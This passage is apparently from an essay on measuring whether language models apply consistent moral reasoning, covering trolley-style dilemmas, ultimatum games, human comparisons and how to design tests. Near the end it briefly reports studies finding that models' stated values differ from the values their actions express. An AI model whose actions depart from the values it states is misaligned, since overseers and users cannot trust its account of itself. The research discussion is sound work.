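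Newer models may be even more consistent. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases. They then added irrelevant details, emotional stories or unrelated chat histories. The lists often changed in length, but their meaning stayed similar. On a scale where 1 means identical, average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases.

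However, a model can list a feature without using it. It could list "five people will die" in both versions of a case and still give opposite verdicts. The similarity score also probably wouldn't fall much if "five people" became "fourteen people", so this method can't easily test how models respond to numbers.

A model can notice the sum without using it, so an explanation that cites the sum is hard to interpret. If a model writes that pushing the man would save four more people than it kills, then declines to push him, it may have considered the sum but given more weight to the ban on killing, as a deontologist would. If it cites the sum both when killing one person saves five and when killing ten saves 14, but acts only in the first case, its explanation is incomplete, because the net gain is four lives both times. The model must have used something else, such as the ratio, the death toll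 or its memory of the famous case.

Asking a model what it used to reach an answer may not help. Bin Tareaf also asked models to identify the games from their instructions, and their ability to do so did not predict any of their behaviour in the games. Whether a model can name or explain the trolley problem may therefore not show whether it is answering from memory.

### Objections

Human moral judgments are also inconsistent. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. If inconsistency proved that a model doesn't weigh outcomes, it would prove the same about people. This is a good reason to reject the simple version of the critic's argument, but it doesn't excuse every inconsistency. Most people in the war dilemma never contradicted themselves, so models don't have to be superhuman to do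 well.

Models also aren't always inconsistent in the same ways as people. In a small survey of 132 people, Sauter and Schirmer found that stressing the benefits of breaking a rule shifted people's answers by about 8 percentage points, while replacing a stranger with someone close to them shifted their answers by about 12. Most of the models shifted more when the benefits were stressed. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't necessarily change their answers in the same cases. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* cites evidence that models can amplify human biases in moral judgments. A mistake in a widely used model also reaches everyone who asks it, whereas different people's mistakes may partly cancel out.

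Another objection is that a crude rule can produce perfect consistency. In the version of the ultimatum game where rejection pays 40, six of the nine offers are below 40, so a model that rejects every offer makes the better-paid choice in at least two thirds of games. The median model made that choice in only 61 percent. Kilov and colleagues likewise point out that a model could pass their test by giving the same generic list for every case.

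The remedy is to combine tests where the answer should stay the same with tests where it should change. A model that always answers no passes the first kind and fails the second, unless it really applies an absolute ban on killing. But a model can pass both with the crude rule of acting whenever more people are saved than killed. Strict utilitarianism requires the same thing when the people are anonymous and the outcomes are certain. To find out whether a model's answers depend on well-being or only on a comparison of two numbers, the researcher has to change something else that utilitarians care about, such as how long each person would otherwise have lived.

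Perhaps a model that serves millions of people shouldn't have a single moral view. Haas and colleagues accept that morality varies across cultures, and think it may take a global effort to develop tests for different cultures. A model could reasonably explain that utilitarians would sacrifice one person to save five and that others wouldn't. But it should then describe the disagreement the same way each time. If it picks a view at random, two people who ask the same question may get opposite advice about whether to kill someone, and neither will learn that the other view exists.

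Different uses may also call for different degrees of sensitivity to context. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal system might need to keep strictly to rules, while a personal assistant might need to respond more to relationships or emotions. They could make models more or less sensitive to context by altering the models' hidden states. A model could still be consistent at each setting, and a researcher could test it against the rule for that setting. But respect for several moral views doesn't explain why relabelling the options would change the answer.

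Finally, a model's answers to hypothetical questions may not predict what it does. Kilov and colleagues warn that reasoning well about written cases doesn't show that a model is morally competent in practice. Shaw and colleagues cite two studies that found a gap between the values models state and the values their actions express. A model's actions can also vary greatly with its instructions, as GPT-5.6 Terra's did in the simulated harvest.

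This objection is weaker for a chatbot giving advice, which affects the world through its answers, than for a model that operates machines or carries out long tasks on its own. For such a model, failing a written test is stronger evidence than passing one, because a model that can't keep the same exchange rate between two wordings of one paragraph is unlikely to keep it through a long task, while one that can might still lose track of the numbers when it has other things to do. Researchers could check this in the simulated harvest by setting up a choice between running the tractor over one animal and running it over five, then changing the numbers.
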